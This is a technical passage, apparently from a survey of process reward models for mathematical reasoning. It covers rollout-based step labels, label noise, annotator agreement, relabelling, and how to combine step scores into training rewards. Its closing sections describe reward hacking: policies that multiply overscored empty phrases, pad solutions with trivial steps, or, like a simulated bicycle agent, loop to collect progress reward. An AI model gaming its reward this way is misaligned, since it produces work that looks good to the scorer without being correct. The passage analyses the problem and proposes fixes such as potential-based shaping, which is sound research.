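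Extra rollouts make the soft label more precise, but they can make the hard label worse, because a single success marks a step as good. Suppose the completer recovers from a faulty step 5% of the time. The hard label then has a 34% chance of marking that step as good with eight rollouts and a 96% chance with 64. Wang and colleagues saw this effect in *Math-Shepherd*, where hard labels agreed with human labels on 86% of steps with four rollouts per step, but on fewer as the number of rollouts increased.

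### Why a high value doesn't mean a correct step

Suppose a strong completer continues from the false line "3+5=9" in the problem (3+5)×2−4. In six of eight rollouts it corrects the sum to 8 and reaches the right answer, 12, so the false line gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of "good". Now suppose a weak completer continues from the correct line "3+5=8" and gets each of the two remaining steps right 40% of the time. Each rollout has a 16% chance of success, so all eight fail about a quarter of the time. When they do, the correct line gets a hard label of "bad".

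A better completer marks fewer correct steps as wrong but more wrong steps as correct. If it corrected every mistake, every step would have a value of 1 and the labels would contain no information about correctness. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* reports that rollout labels differ substantially from human ones regardless of the completer's ability or the number of rollouts. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a PRM trained on such labels learns only how likely the completer is to succeed.

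Zhang and colleagues measured the consequences by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. The table gives the PRMs' F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, their own data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
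| A language model's judgements of the same solutions | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The second and third rows use the same solutions, so the difference between them comes from the labels. Rollout labels worked best on grade-school problems, where a completer seldom fails after a correct step. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on these labels marked an error in 59% of the error-free solutions, as one would expect if many correct steps in hard problems had received low values.

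Lucky solutions such as 9, 18, 12 cause the opposite mistake, because they end with a value of 1. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the ProcessBench solutions that have a correct answer but a faulty step. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in an average of 3.8% of them across the four problem sets, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels.

The difference also affects how to score a whole solution. Multiplying step scores makes sense if each one is the probability that a step is correct. But if a correct solution to a hard problem has values of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 after its three steps, the product is only 0.1, because the low early values reflect difficulties the solution later overcame. Zhang and colleagues found that for PRMs trained on rollouts, selecting solutions by the last score alone worked better than using the product or the minimum. For PRMs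 trained on judgements by people or by a language model, the last score worked worse than the other two. Using the last score makes a PRM work much like an ORM, since the answer is usually visible by the last step.

### Spending rollouts where they help

Math-Shepherd gave every step the same number of rollouts, eight. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way with a 7-billion-parameter completer. They then used reward models to choose among 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model. On 500 MATH problems, the PRM's choice was correct 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. On GSM8K, the PRM reached 93.2% and the ORM 91.8%. The labels were noticeably worse when the completer hadn't been trained on the questions, so they may be less reliable for new kinds of problems.

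*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which reduces the computation needed by finding the first error with binary search and keeping the rollouts for later use. In one of the paper's examples, the value is 0.25 after step 4, 0.5 after step 6 and zero after step 7, so the search places the first error at step 7. The method can next search the failed rollouts from steps 4 and 6 for errors, since these are also wrong solutions that share a promising beginning.

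To decide which failed rollout $r$ to search, it gives each one a score,

$$Q(s,r)=\alpha^{\,1-\text{MC}(s)}\,\beta^{\,\text{len}(r)/L},$$

and adds a bonus for prefixes it has visited less often. $\text{MC}(s)$ is the estimated value of the prefix $s$ that the rollout started from, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are at most 1. With $\alpha=0.5$ and rollouts of equal length, a failure from a prefix with a value of 0.9 scores 1.7 times as high as one from a prefix with a value of 0.1. The search therefore favours mistakes that the model usually avoids, much as Lightman and colleagues favoured convincing wrong answers.

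Luo and colleagues collected over 1.5 million step labels without human annotators. A vote weighted by their PRM's scores raised a Gemini Pro model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%, and Gemma 2 27B's from 42.3% to 58.2%. Voting alone would account for part of the gain. *MM-PRM* (2025) applied the same search to problems with pictures and obtained about 747,000 labels from 10,000 problems.

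The number of rollouts can also vary from step to step. By the formula above, a standard error of 0.1 requires 25 rollouts for a step with a value of 0.5, but only five for a step with a value of 0.05 or 0.95. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) start with six rollouts per step and sort these rollouts into three groups by length and the model's confidence. They then add rollouts to the most uncertain group until the estimate is precise enough or the total reaches 32. Steps with values between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 rollouts on average, and those below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven. They report that the usual fixed number is 16.

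This allocation suits soft labels, which Ma and colleagues use. A hard label depends on whether the value is above zero, so it is most uncertain when every rollout so far has failed. If a step's true value is 10%, its first seven rollouts all fail 48% of the time, and stopping there would mark the step as bad.

Ma and colleagues' PRM was somewhat better than earlier PRMs at choosing solutions. When each PRM picked the best of N solutions from a 9-billion-parameter GLM model, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 31.7% with Ma and colleagues' PRM, 30.9% with a PRM trained on PRM800K, and 30.2% with Math-Shepherd. However, some of the new PRM's training problems came from MATH500, one of the four benchmarks. On the other three, its lead over the PRM800K model falls to less than half a percentage point. The three PRMs were also trained on different solutions, so these results don't isolate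 the effect of adaptive allocation.

### Predicting correctness and success separately

A single score can't distinguish a false step that the model will probably repair from a true step that it will probably follow with a mistake. BiRM, the model with two outputs from Chen and colleagues' *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, gives each quantity its own score. One output learns correctness from the judgements of another language model, DeepSeek-V3. The other learns value from eight rollouts per step. The combined score is

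$$f(s_t)=g(s_t)+\beta\,h(s_t),$$

where $g$ combines the correctness scores of the steps so far, $h$ is the predicted chance of success, and $\beta$ sets the balance. The idea comes from A*, a classic path-finding algorithm that adds the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the cost still to come.

Suppose the correctness scores are again 0.1 per step for the solution 9, 18, 12 and 0.9 per step for a clean one. Both solutions have the right answer, so $h=1$. With $\beta=1$ and $g$ as the product of the step scores, the totals are 1.001 and 1.73.

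Chen and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model on Qwen2.5-7B and used each to choose among 512 solutions per problem. The training data did not include Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese exam questions.

| Choice of solution | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 87.8% | 57.6% | 45.2% |
| ORM | 91.3% | 59.4% | 41.3% |
| PRM trained on correctness | 92.9% | 58.4% | 47.3% |
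| Math-Shepherd | 91.7% | 60.4% | 46.5% |
| BiRM | 93.2% | 63.4% | 50.4% |

As the number of solutions increased from 128 to 512, the correctness PRM's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.3% to 58.4%, while BiRM's rose from 62.4% to 63.4%. Much of BiRM's improvement over the correctness PRM doesn't depend on rollouts. When Chen and colleagues instead trained the value output on labels copied from each solution's outcome to all its steps, BiRM still reached 61.1% with 512 solutions.

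Predictions of success should be most useful for guiding a search through unfinished solutions. In beam search with a Llama 3.1 8B model and 100 samples in total, BiRM reached 46.1% on MATH-500, compared with 42.3% for the PRM and 41.1% for the ORM. Such predictions may not be reliable in general, though. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that the scores of the PRM it tested were poor estimates of the chance of success and became less reliable deeper into a solution. Its tree searches did no better than best-of-N, despite using more computation.

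### Finding errors without an answer key

All the rollout methods need the correct final answer, and so does *FreePRM*, although it needs no step labels. In May 2026, Gadetsky and colleagues introduced a training method for PRMs that uses neither step labels nor final answers. They call the result an unsupervised PRM, or uPRM.

The method starts with a language model's estimate of where the first error is. For each possible position, a program inserts a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the step at that position. It then multiplies the probabilities the language model gives to these signs, just as a PRM's step scores combine into a probability for each position. In the solution 9, 18, 12, suppose the model gives 30% to a plus after the first step and 40% to a minus after the second. The estimated probability that the first error is at step 2 is then 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.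 The position's score is the logarithm of this product.

Scoring each solution separately in this way is an ordinary use of a language model as a judge. Gadetsky and colleagues instead join about 13 solutions into one text and score all their proposed labels together. The labels on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones, so a set of labels scores well if each label is likely under the model given the others. The PRM, which is the same language model with a few added weights, proposes an error position for every solution. Reinforcement learning then makes proposals with high joint scores more likely. Once trained, the PRM processes one solution at a time.

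Language models tend to continue a repeated pattern, so the joint score is high if every solution in the text is labeled "first step wrong", or every one is labeled "no error", whatever the solutions contain. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty when these two labels account for more than about three quarters of the batch. Another term in the training objective rewards spread-out predictions, which stops the PRM from settling on one position too early.

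On ProcessBench, uPRM scored 58.3 on GSM8K, 52.6 on MATH, 42.7 on OlympiadBench and 39.8 on Omni-MATH, an average of 48.4. The same language model averaged 37.2 when it judged solutions one at a time. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the PRM trained on human labels averaged 56.5 and their best 7-billion-parameter PRM averaged 73.5. So uPRM is better at finding errors than the PRMs in the table above that were trained on rollouts alone, but worse than the one trained on human labels, which it trails by about ten points on the easier sets, GSM8K and MATH, and by 4.5 on Omni-MATH. The comparison is rough, because uPRM uses a general model with 14 billion parameters and the others use a mathematical model with 7 billion.

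Gadetsky and colleagues also compared how well PRMs choose among eight solutions. The uPRM averaged 60.1% on three benchmarks, and the supervised PRMs averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%. This is weak evidence that the uPRM is as good as the supervised PRMs, because good and bad PRMs score almost the same on this test. The original Math-Shepherd PRM scored 60.4% and Zhang and colleagues' best 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 60.6%, although their F1 scores on ProcessBench are 31.5 and 73.5.

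uPRM needs no labels for its training signal, but its training solutions came from PRM800K, for which Lightman and colleagues had used the answer key to pick mostly solutions with wrong answers. It is still unknown whether the method works as well on unselected solutions.

### What people still need to label

A small set of human labels can show how often steps with a given estimated value are correct. People label a few hundred steps that already have rollout values, then count how many are correct in each range of values. With 100 labels per range, the standard error is at most five percentage points. Easy and hard problems need separate counts, because one successful rollout in eight may indicate a mistake in an easy problem and a sound step in a hard one. Human labels can also help set the threshold for turning estimated values into hard labels. Zhang and colleagues compared several thresholds,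 partly by testing the resulting PRMs against the expert labels in ProcessBench. Counting a step as good after a single successful rollout worked best, and performance fell as they required more successes.

The labels also need an audit on the problems that matter. Wang and colleagues' figure of 86% comes from 160 grade-school steps, so its 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 91% applies only to such steps. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the PRM trained on rollouts beat the one trained on human labels on GSM8K but had less than half the other's F1 score on both olympiad-level sets, so an audit limited to GSM8K would have been misleading. Best-of-N accuracy is no substitute for an audit, since the PRM trained on rollouts scored slightly higher in their best-of-8 test (65.9% against 64.9%) despite its much lower F1 scores on the olympiad-level sets.

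Rollouts can't supply labels for tasks whose results can't be checked against a key, such as a legal opinion or a research plan. The 10,000 problems behind MM-PRM, for example, all had to have a unique, verifiable answer. A language model's judgements, or a method like uPRM, could in principle supply the labels instead, but Gadetsky and colleagues tested uPRM only on mathematics. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists a few step-level test sets for other fields, including Big-Bench Mistake for logic and MR-Ben, which covers seven areas including medicine, biology and code. In fields without a test set, developers would have to pay experts to label one before they could tell whether their estimated labels were accurate.

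## What errors in step labels do

Experts make mistakes too, so even a carefully labelled test set contains some false labels. The harm depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. With random mistakes, the model needs more labels to learn the same thing. But if annotators all accept the same invalid argument, the model learns to treat it as valid, and further labels from them reinforce the error.

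### Labels flipped at random

Suppose a certain kind of step is wrong with probability $p$, and annotators give the opposite of the true label with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the step. The share of these steps with the label "wrong" is then

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p .$$

If each label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, the measured difference in error rate between two kinds of step is $1-2\varepsilon$ times the true difference. For example, if one kind is wrong 60% of the time and another 40%, the error rates measured from the labels at $\varepsilon=0.1$ are 58% and 42%, so the gap falls from 20 points to 16. The number of labels needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so label errors multiply that number by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

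| Labels flipped | Signal left | Labels required, compared with perfect ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 50% | none | no number is enough |

A model trained on enough of these labels still ranks the steps correctly, and its score crosses 50% at the right place because $p=0.5$ gives $p'=0.5$.

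The table applies when right and wrong steps are about equally common. Suppose instead that only 5% of steps are wrong and annotators flip 10% of the labels. They correctly label 4.5% of all steps "wrong" and mistakenly label another 9.5% "wrong", so two thirds of the "wrong" labels are false. Telling a 5% risk of error from a 6% risk then takes about four times as many labels as it would with error-free labels, rather than 1.6 times.

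Annotators may also miss errors more often than they mark correct steps wrong. With a false-alarm rate of $a$ and a miss rate of $b$, the share of "wrong" labels is $a+(1-a-b)\,p$, where $p$ is the true risk of error. At $a=2\%$ and $b=40\%$, the model's reported risk reaches 50% only when the true risk reaches 83%. Collecting more labels doesn't change this threshold, but anyone who knows both rates can solve for $p$ and correct the scores.

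A false label does more damage when the model has few other labels for similar steps. If annotators flip 20% of labels and a model has a single label for some kind of step, it learns the wrong label 20% of the time. With five labels, the majority is wrong 6% of the time, and with 25 it is wrong 0.04% of the time. The harm depends on how many labels cover similar steps, rather than on the total in the dataset. PRM800K has 800,000 labels, but perhaps only a handful on any one rarely used inequality. A large network can also memorise a small dataset, including its false labels.

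### Mistakes that annotators share

Suppose every annotator accepts the step from $x^2=3x$ to $x=3$, which divides by $x$ and so loses the solution $x=0$. A PRM trained on their labels learns to accept it too, and adding more such labels doesn't correct the error. Because the annotators all agree, comparing duplicate labels doesn't reveal it either.

*LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps in written proofs by trying to check them in the proof language Lean, without human annotators. In a blind audit, the language model Claude Opus 5 disputed only one of 52 proofs labeled "correct", but found no error in 20 of 47 labeled "incorrect". Some of the false labels arose because the Lean version applied an equation in the wrong direction. In 28 of 30 such failures, the judge considered the written step sound. These failures make up 2.7% of the errors in the unfiltered data. Labeling more proofs this way would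 add more of the same false labels.

Instructions can have the same effect on people. Lightman and colleagues told annotators to give a negative label to any step whose computations they couldn't easily verify. That rule is reasonable if the goal is readable solutions, but a PRM trained on the labels also learns to penalise correct steps that skip some working. Zeng and colleagues gave their automatic labeller a similar rule.

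Reference solutions may also give annotators a shared bias. Uesato and colleagues showed them to annotators and at first also asked the annotators to correct each faulty step. The corrections sometimes stayed too close to the reference even when the model had been following a different, valid approach. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid this bias. Zheng and colleagues supplied them for ProcessBench because even annotators with doctoral-level training hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve the problem.

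### How one mistake spreads

With prefix labels, one annotation mistake can produce several false labels. Suppose the first error in a 20-step solution is at step 12, but the annotator marks step 7. If the project labels everything from the mark onwards "wrong", as Uesato and colleagues did, steps 7 to 11 all get false labels. If the annotator marks step 15 instead, steps 12 to 14 are falsely labelled "right". A mark $k$ steps from the true position produces $k$ false prefix labels. These errors all come from one decision, so the formula for independent flips understates the harm.

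If step 7 is marked as the error when the real error is at step 12, leaving the steps after the mark unlabelled limits the damage. Only step 7 gets a false label, although the real error gets no label. Local labels also limit the damage. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, labels only the places where a violation occurs, so an early violation doesn't automatically make later, unchanged steps wrong. Under such a scheme, the same mistake produces two false labels, one at step 7 and one at step 12.

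Small error rates also accumulate, just as they do when a PRM scores a long solution. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per step, an annotator wrongly rejects 33% of correct 20-step solutions. After a false alarm, every later prefix label is also false. Across all correct 20-step solutions, an average of 3.7 of the 20 prefix labels are false, or 19%.

*AudioProcessBench* records the type and position of each error. A later step that relies on an earlier error gets the same type as that error, so if the first type is misjudged, the whole chain is labeled with the wrong type.

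### When the visible error comes after its cause

Even a careful annotator can place the mark too late, because a mistake may look sound until something contradicts it. Suppose a shirt costs $20 after a 20% discount, and a model works out its original price:

1. The discount is 20% of 20 dollars, which is 4 dollars.
2. The original price was therefore 24 dollars.
3. Check: 20% off 24 dollars leaves 19.20 dollars, not 20.

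Step 1 takes the percentage of the wrong price, but the contradiction appears at step 3, which is correct. An annotator who misses the error in step 1 and marks step 3 instead gives steps 1 and 2 false "right" prefix labels. If the project treats the mark as a local label, the model also learns to treat a sound check as an error.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, study this gap between where an error starts and where it becomes visible. A checker usually works forwards through a solution, asking whether each step follows from the problem and the steps accepted so far. They call this incoming evidence, and they add outgoing evidence, which is whether the step can serve as a premise for the next one. In the shirt example, step 2 may pass the incoming test if the checker has already accepted step 1, but it fails the outgoing test because step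 3 contradicts it.

This flags the error one step earlier, but step 2 is still not the origin. The method, PRO, therefore continues the search. Where the two tests disagree, it splits the pair of steps into smaller units and tests them again. A language model then proposes up to five possible origins, and PRO rewrites each one to see whether the repaired step passes both tests. It chooses an origin based on the results and the order of the steps.

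In a structured arithmetic task, PRO did better relative to forward checking as problems got deeper. At the smallest size, PRO scored 98.4%, compared with 99.4% for the forward checker. At the largest, PRO scored 56.5%, compared with 46.6%. On medical reasoning, PRO's search for hidden causes found 8 to 15 percentage points more of the errors, depending on the language model, but it also flagged more sound reasoning, so its accuracy on error-free solutions fell by 2 to 11 points. The gains on grade-school mathematics were smaller, from nothing to about 6 points.

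These experiments tested language models as checkers, not human annotators. But a person who reads a solution once from the beginning has the same limited evidence, so it makes sense to ask annotators who find a contradiction to go back and look for its cause. This is consistent with Uesato and colleagues' rule that a step counts as a mistake if the model would have to undo it.

### How reliable human step labels are

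Uesato and colleagues accepted only 21 of 91 candidate annotators. To pass, candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions on which three of the researchers had agreed. The team then collected duplicate labels for 20% of the training problems. Four of the 21 annotators agreed with the other annotators less than 75% of the time, and a manual check showed that the errors were usually theirs. Dropping their work removed 21% of the data.

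After that, two annotators identified the same first wrong step 92% of the time. This figure is slightly too high because it comes from the same problems the team used to decide which annotators to drop.

Agreement was much weaker for evaluation, where all the solutions had correct final answers. Two annotators gave the same verdict on the whole solution 87% of the time, but most of this could have been chance. If each of them accepted 89% of solutions without reading them, they would still agree on $0.89^2+0.11^2$, or 80.4%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the annotators used:

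$$\kappa = \frac{0.87-0.804}{1-0.804} \approx 0.34 .$$

Uesato and colleagues report the same value, compared with 0.915 for finding the first wrong step in the training data. They explain that a solution with a wrong answer often has one clear mistake, whereas errors in a solution with the right answer can be subtle. Lucky solutions such as 9, 18, 12 are thus a case where step labels are most useful but human labels are least reliable.

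The trace error rates from 2022 have wide ranges for this reason. The lower end counts a solution only if both raters found an error, and the upper end counts it if either did. For the policy trained on human solutions, the range is 0.5% to 6.5% with PRM reranking and 0.6% to 8.3% with ORM reranking. For the policy trained only on final answers, with majority voting, the range is 7.9% to 31.7%, which overlaps slightly with the ORM range and not at all with the PRM range.

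Lightman and colleagues screened PRM800K's annotators with 30 test questions and admitted those who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. They mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round of labelling and removed annotators whose work got worse. Zeng and colleagues put the finished dataset's accuracy at around 80%, but they cite an online discussion, not a published audit. They give this figure alongside an estimate of the share of whole solutions labelled correctly in their own data. If the 80% also refers to whole solutions, an error rate of only about 2% per step would be enough to produce it, since PRM800K has about 11 labels per solution.

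ProcessBench provides better evidence on hard problems. Three experts marked the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth expert, and a fifth if necessary, until three agreed. The table shows the share of solutions on which the first three all agreed.

| Problems | Solutions without errors | Solutions with errors |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.9% | 66.7% |
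| MATH | 91.9% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 80.1% | 47.8% |

Experts find it harder to agree unanimously on faulty solutions, partly because they have to name the same step. The true rates are lower than the table shows because it omits the roughly 30% of solutions that the team discarded, mostly for lack of agreement. A PRM's score on ProcessBench therefore measures its performance on errors that experts can agree on.

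*LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for logical and scientific reasoning, required only two of three annotators to agree and discarded about 15%. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), two physicians judged 5,763 steps of medical reasoning and agreed on 84.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.69. If their errors were independent and equally frequent, each physician was wrong about 8% of the time. The true rate may be higher, because both started from the same computer-generated annotation and could have accepted the same mistakes.

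Automatic labels can have error rates close to these. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, a 2026 study of software testing, a manual check changed 46 of 450 rollout-based labels, or 10.2%. In *PRO-Step*, a 2026 study of models that search for information, people agreed with 84% of a language model's step labels on 50 runs. If all the disagreements were random errors by the automatic labeller, the two projects would need about 1.6 and 2.2 times as many labels, respectively, as they would if the labels were perfect.

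### Letting a model correct its own labels

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, from January 2026, studies much noisier data. To measure the noise, the researchers used seven Qwen2.5 models to produce hard Monte Carlo labels for steps from the PRM800K test set, then compared these with the human labels. Only 61% to 67% matched, though some of the mismatches may be human errors.

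Their first remedy counts a rollout as a failure for a step if it succeeds only because the model later corrected that step. To identify these rollouts, a language model checks each successful one for a later step that explicitly makes the correction. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 71%.

The second remedy changes labels during training. The researchers train a PRM on the filtered data and use it to score every step. If a step's score $r$ differs from its current label $y$ by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label. They then train again on the revised labels. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three rounds. For example, a step with the label 1 and a score of 0.4 gets the new label 0.4 in the first round. A score of 0.75 would leave the label at 1 in the first round, but the same score would replace it in the second.

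The study trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 128,000 solutions:

| Training labels | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Filtered | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| Filtered, then revised by the PRM | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Together, the two remedies raise F1 by 27 points, and each contributes about half. In one solution, the model treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on the original labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final version scored it 35.8. The improvement in choosing answers is less impressive, because a majority vote among the same eight solutions reached 75.8%.

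The researchers found that about three in ten labels still differ from the human ones after filtering. This weakens their case for relabelling, which is that few false labels remain, so a strong disagreement between the PRM and a label probably means the label is wrong. The differences follow a pattern, since rollouts tend to fail after correct steps in hard problems. If a PRM has learned this pattern, its scores match the false labels, so relabelling leaves them unchanged and may overwrite the few true labels that contradict the pattern. By the last round, the labels are close to the PRM's own scores, so their agreement is no longer evidence that either is right.

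When most labels are already accurate, replacing those a PRM strongly disagrees with can add more errors than it removes. Suppose 2% of 1,000 human labels are false, and the PRM strongly disagrees with 80% of the false labels and 5% of the true ones. It then replaces 16 false labels and 49 true ones. A project with careful human labels would do better to send those 65 steps back to an annotator. It should also keep the original labels and test every revision on human-labelled steps outside the training data. The researchers tested their PRMs only on finding errors and choosing solutions, not as rewards for training a policy, which might learn to exploit the mistakes that remain.

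### Comparing the remedies

Changing the loss requires no new labels. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, a PRM that correctly gives a step a score of 0.99 pays 4.6 if the label is falsely "wrong" and 0.01 if it is "right". One false label therefore adds as much to the loss as about 460 true ones. A robust loss limits this effect. If the penalty is the absolute difference $\ell=|y-r|$, it can't exceed 1, and the penalties for the two possible labels always add up to 1. With random flips, the average penalty becomes

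$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell + \varepsilon\,(1-\ell) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell ,$$

which is lowest for the same scores as with clean labels. The drawback is that this loss favours scores of exactly 0 or 1. If a kind of step is right 70% of the time, the best score is 1, so a product of step scores no longer estimates the chance that a solution is correct. The loss also does nothing about shared mistakes.

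An "unsure" option keeps some errors out of the data. Suppose annotators are sure about 80% of steps and get 95% of those right, but get only 60% right when they guess on the rest. A guess is then worth 0.04 of a perfect label by the factor $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, and a confident judgement is worth 0.81. The guesses are a fifth of the labels but supply about 1% of the information. Dropping them loses little information on average, but they may be the only labels on the hardest kinds of step, so someone more experienced should review those steps.

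In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 scanned documents, annotators could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether a label was right. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure", and the audit reports the cases that remained unclear separately from errors and correct labels. PRM800K's "neutral" label is less clear. Lightman and colleagues describe it as a sign of ambiguity, but under their detailed instructions annotators also apply it to correct steps that make no progress, so users of the data can't tell from the label alone which meaning an annotator intended.

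Duplicate labels reduce random errors, but they use many labels that could have gone to new steps. If three annotators each independently mislabel 10% of steps, their majority label is wrong on 2.8%. But three labels on three different steps are worth $3\times0.8^2$, or 1.9 perfect labels, while one majority label is worth 0.89. For training, it is therefore usually better to label new steps and duplicate only enough to measure the error rate and find unreliable annotators. Duplicates are more useful in test sets, where a false label distorts every later comparison. Uesato and colleagues collected duplicates for their validation set of 162 solutions and settled the disagreements themselves.

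A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most annotators make. In *NoiseBench* (2024), which covers labels for names in news articles, the noise share was 36.6% for majority votes among crowd workers and 5.5% for expert labels. Better instructions can help, and in *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark of answers to questions about images, they raised the rate of unanimous verdicts on correctness from 61% to 75%. But instructions with a mistaken rule can raise agreement just as well.

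Expert adjudication can correct shared mistakes, but it takes the most time. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of models that operate computers, three annotators judged each run independently and wrote down their reasons, and experienced researchers settled the disagreements. Labelling, review and a second check of the hardest cases took about 800 hours. *Thomson* (2026) similarly recommends that annotators label independently before any discussion and reconcile their labels only where necessary. But a reviewer who sees only disagreements will miss a mistake that every annotator accepted, such as the step from $x^2=3x$ to $x=3$. The reviewer in the RVL-CDIP audit also checked a sample of the "yes" answers, and a step-labelling project can similarly check a random sample of the labels on which its annotators agree.

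## Using step labels as rewards

Using a reward model to rank finished solutions only selects among texts the policy already generates. Training on those scores changes what the policy generates, so texts that score higher than they should become more common.

Suppose one solution in a thousand contains an empty phrase, and a PRM wrongly scores such solutions one point too high. A pool of eight solutions includes one of them 0.8% of the time, and a pool of 1,860, the largest that Lightman and colleagues used, includes one 84% of the time. Reinforcement learning goes further. It usually penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, and Jia and colleagues give the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

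$$\pi(\tau)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{\,r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a whole solution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. At $\beta=0.1$, one extra point of reward multiplies a solution's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Solutions with the empty phrase then grow from 0.1% to 96% of the output.

### Sum, product or minimum

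Reinforcement learning normally maximises the sum of the step rewards. Emadi argues that this is the wrong target when a single error invalidates the whole sequence. If each of 100 steps is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the expected sum is 99, but only $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of the sequences are fully correct.

That comparison doesn't show that training on the sum produces a worse policy. In Emadi's model every step has the same chance $p$ of being right, so the sum $Hp$ and the product $p^H$ rise together and the same policy maximises both. Different policies can maximise them when a policy can sacrifice one step to do better on the others. Suppose policy A writes ten-step proofs in which nine steps are always right and one is always wrong, because it skips the difficult part. Policy B attempts every step and gets each one right 85% of the time. A has the higher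 expected sum, 9 compared with 8.5, but none of its proofs are valid, while about 20% of B's are.

Maximising the product would favour B, but the product gives a weak policy very little to learn from. As $p$ improves, the sum rises at the rate $H$ and the product at the rate $Hp^{H-1}$. For 100 steps at $p=0.95$, the product's gradient is 0.6% of the sum's. Emadi therefore proposes a mixture,

$$J_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,J_{\text{sum}} + \lambda\,J_{\text{product}},$$

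with $\lambda$ rising as the policy improves. The balance also shifts by itself. At a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.8, the product supplies 2% of the gradient when $p$ is 0.95, 60% when it is 0.99 and 78% when it is 0.999.

Wang and colleagues ranked solutions by their minimum step score, which is the score of the worst step. When used as a training reward, the minimum depends on only one step at a time, so improving the other steps doesn't raise the reward until the worst step improves.

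Adding up step rewards can also favor long sequences over correct solutions. With a reward of 1 per correct step, 20 trivial steps that never reach the answer earn 20 points, while a five-step solution earns 5. Even with a bonus of 10 for the right answer, the solution earns only 15. The table compares the three rules on invented PRM scores of 0.9 for a step that advances the solution, 0.99 for a trivial step and 0.1 for a false one.

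| What the policy writes | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five real steps that solve the problem | 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| The same five steps and 15 trivial ones | 19.4 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Twenty trivial steps and no solution | 19.8 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Nineteen trivial steps and a false one | 18.9 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The false step lowers the product and the minimum much more than it lowers the sum. The product also discourages padding. But all three rules give 20 trivial steps a higher score than the real solution, because a step that attempts nothing is rarely wrong. Correctness scores therefore need to be combined with either a reward for the final result or a measure of progress.

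### Paying for progress

A poorly designed measure of progress is just as easy to exploit. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Give every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, such as the share of the task already complete. Then reward the move from $s$ to the next situation $s'$ with

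$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma=1$, an agent that goes from a potential of 0.2 to 0.6, falls back and returns earns +0.4, −0.4 and +0.4, so the loop gains it nothing. Twenty trivial steps that leave the potential at 0.2 earn nothing either.

The proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged takes one line. Over a sequence of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

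$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

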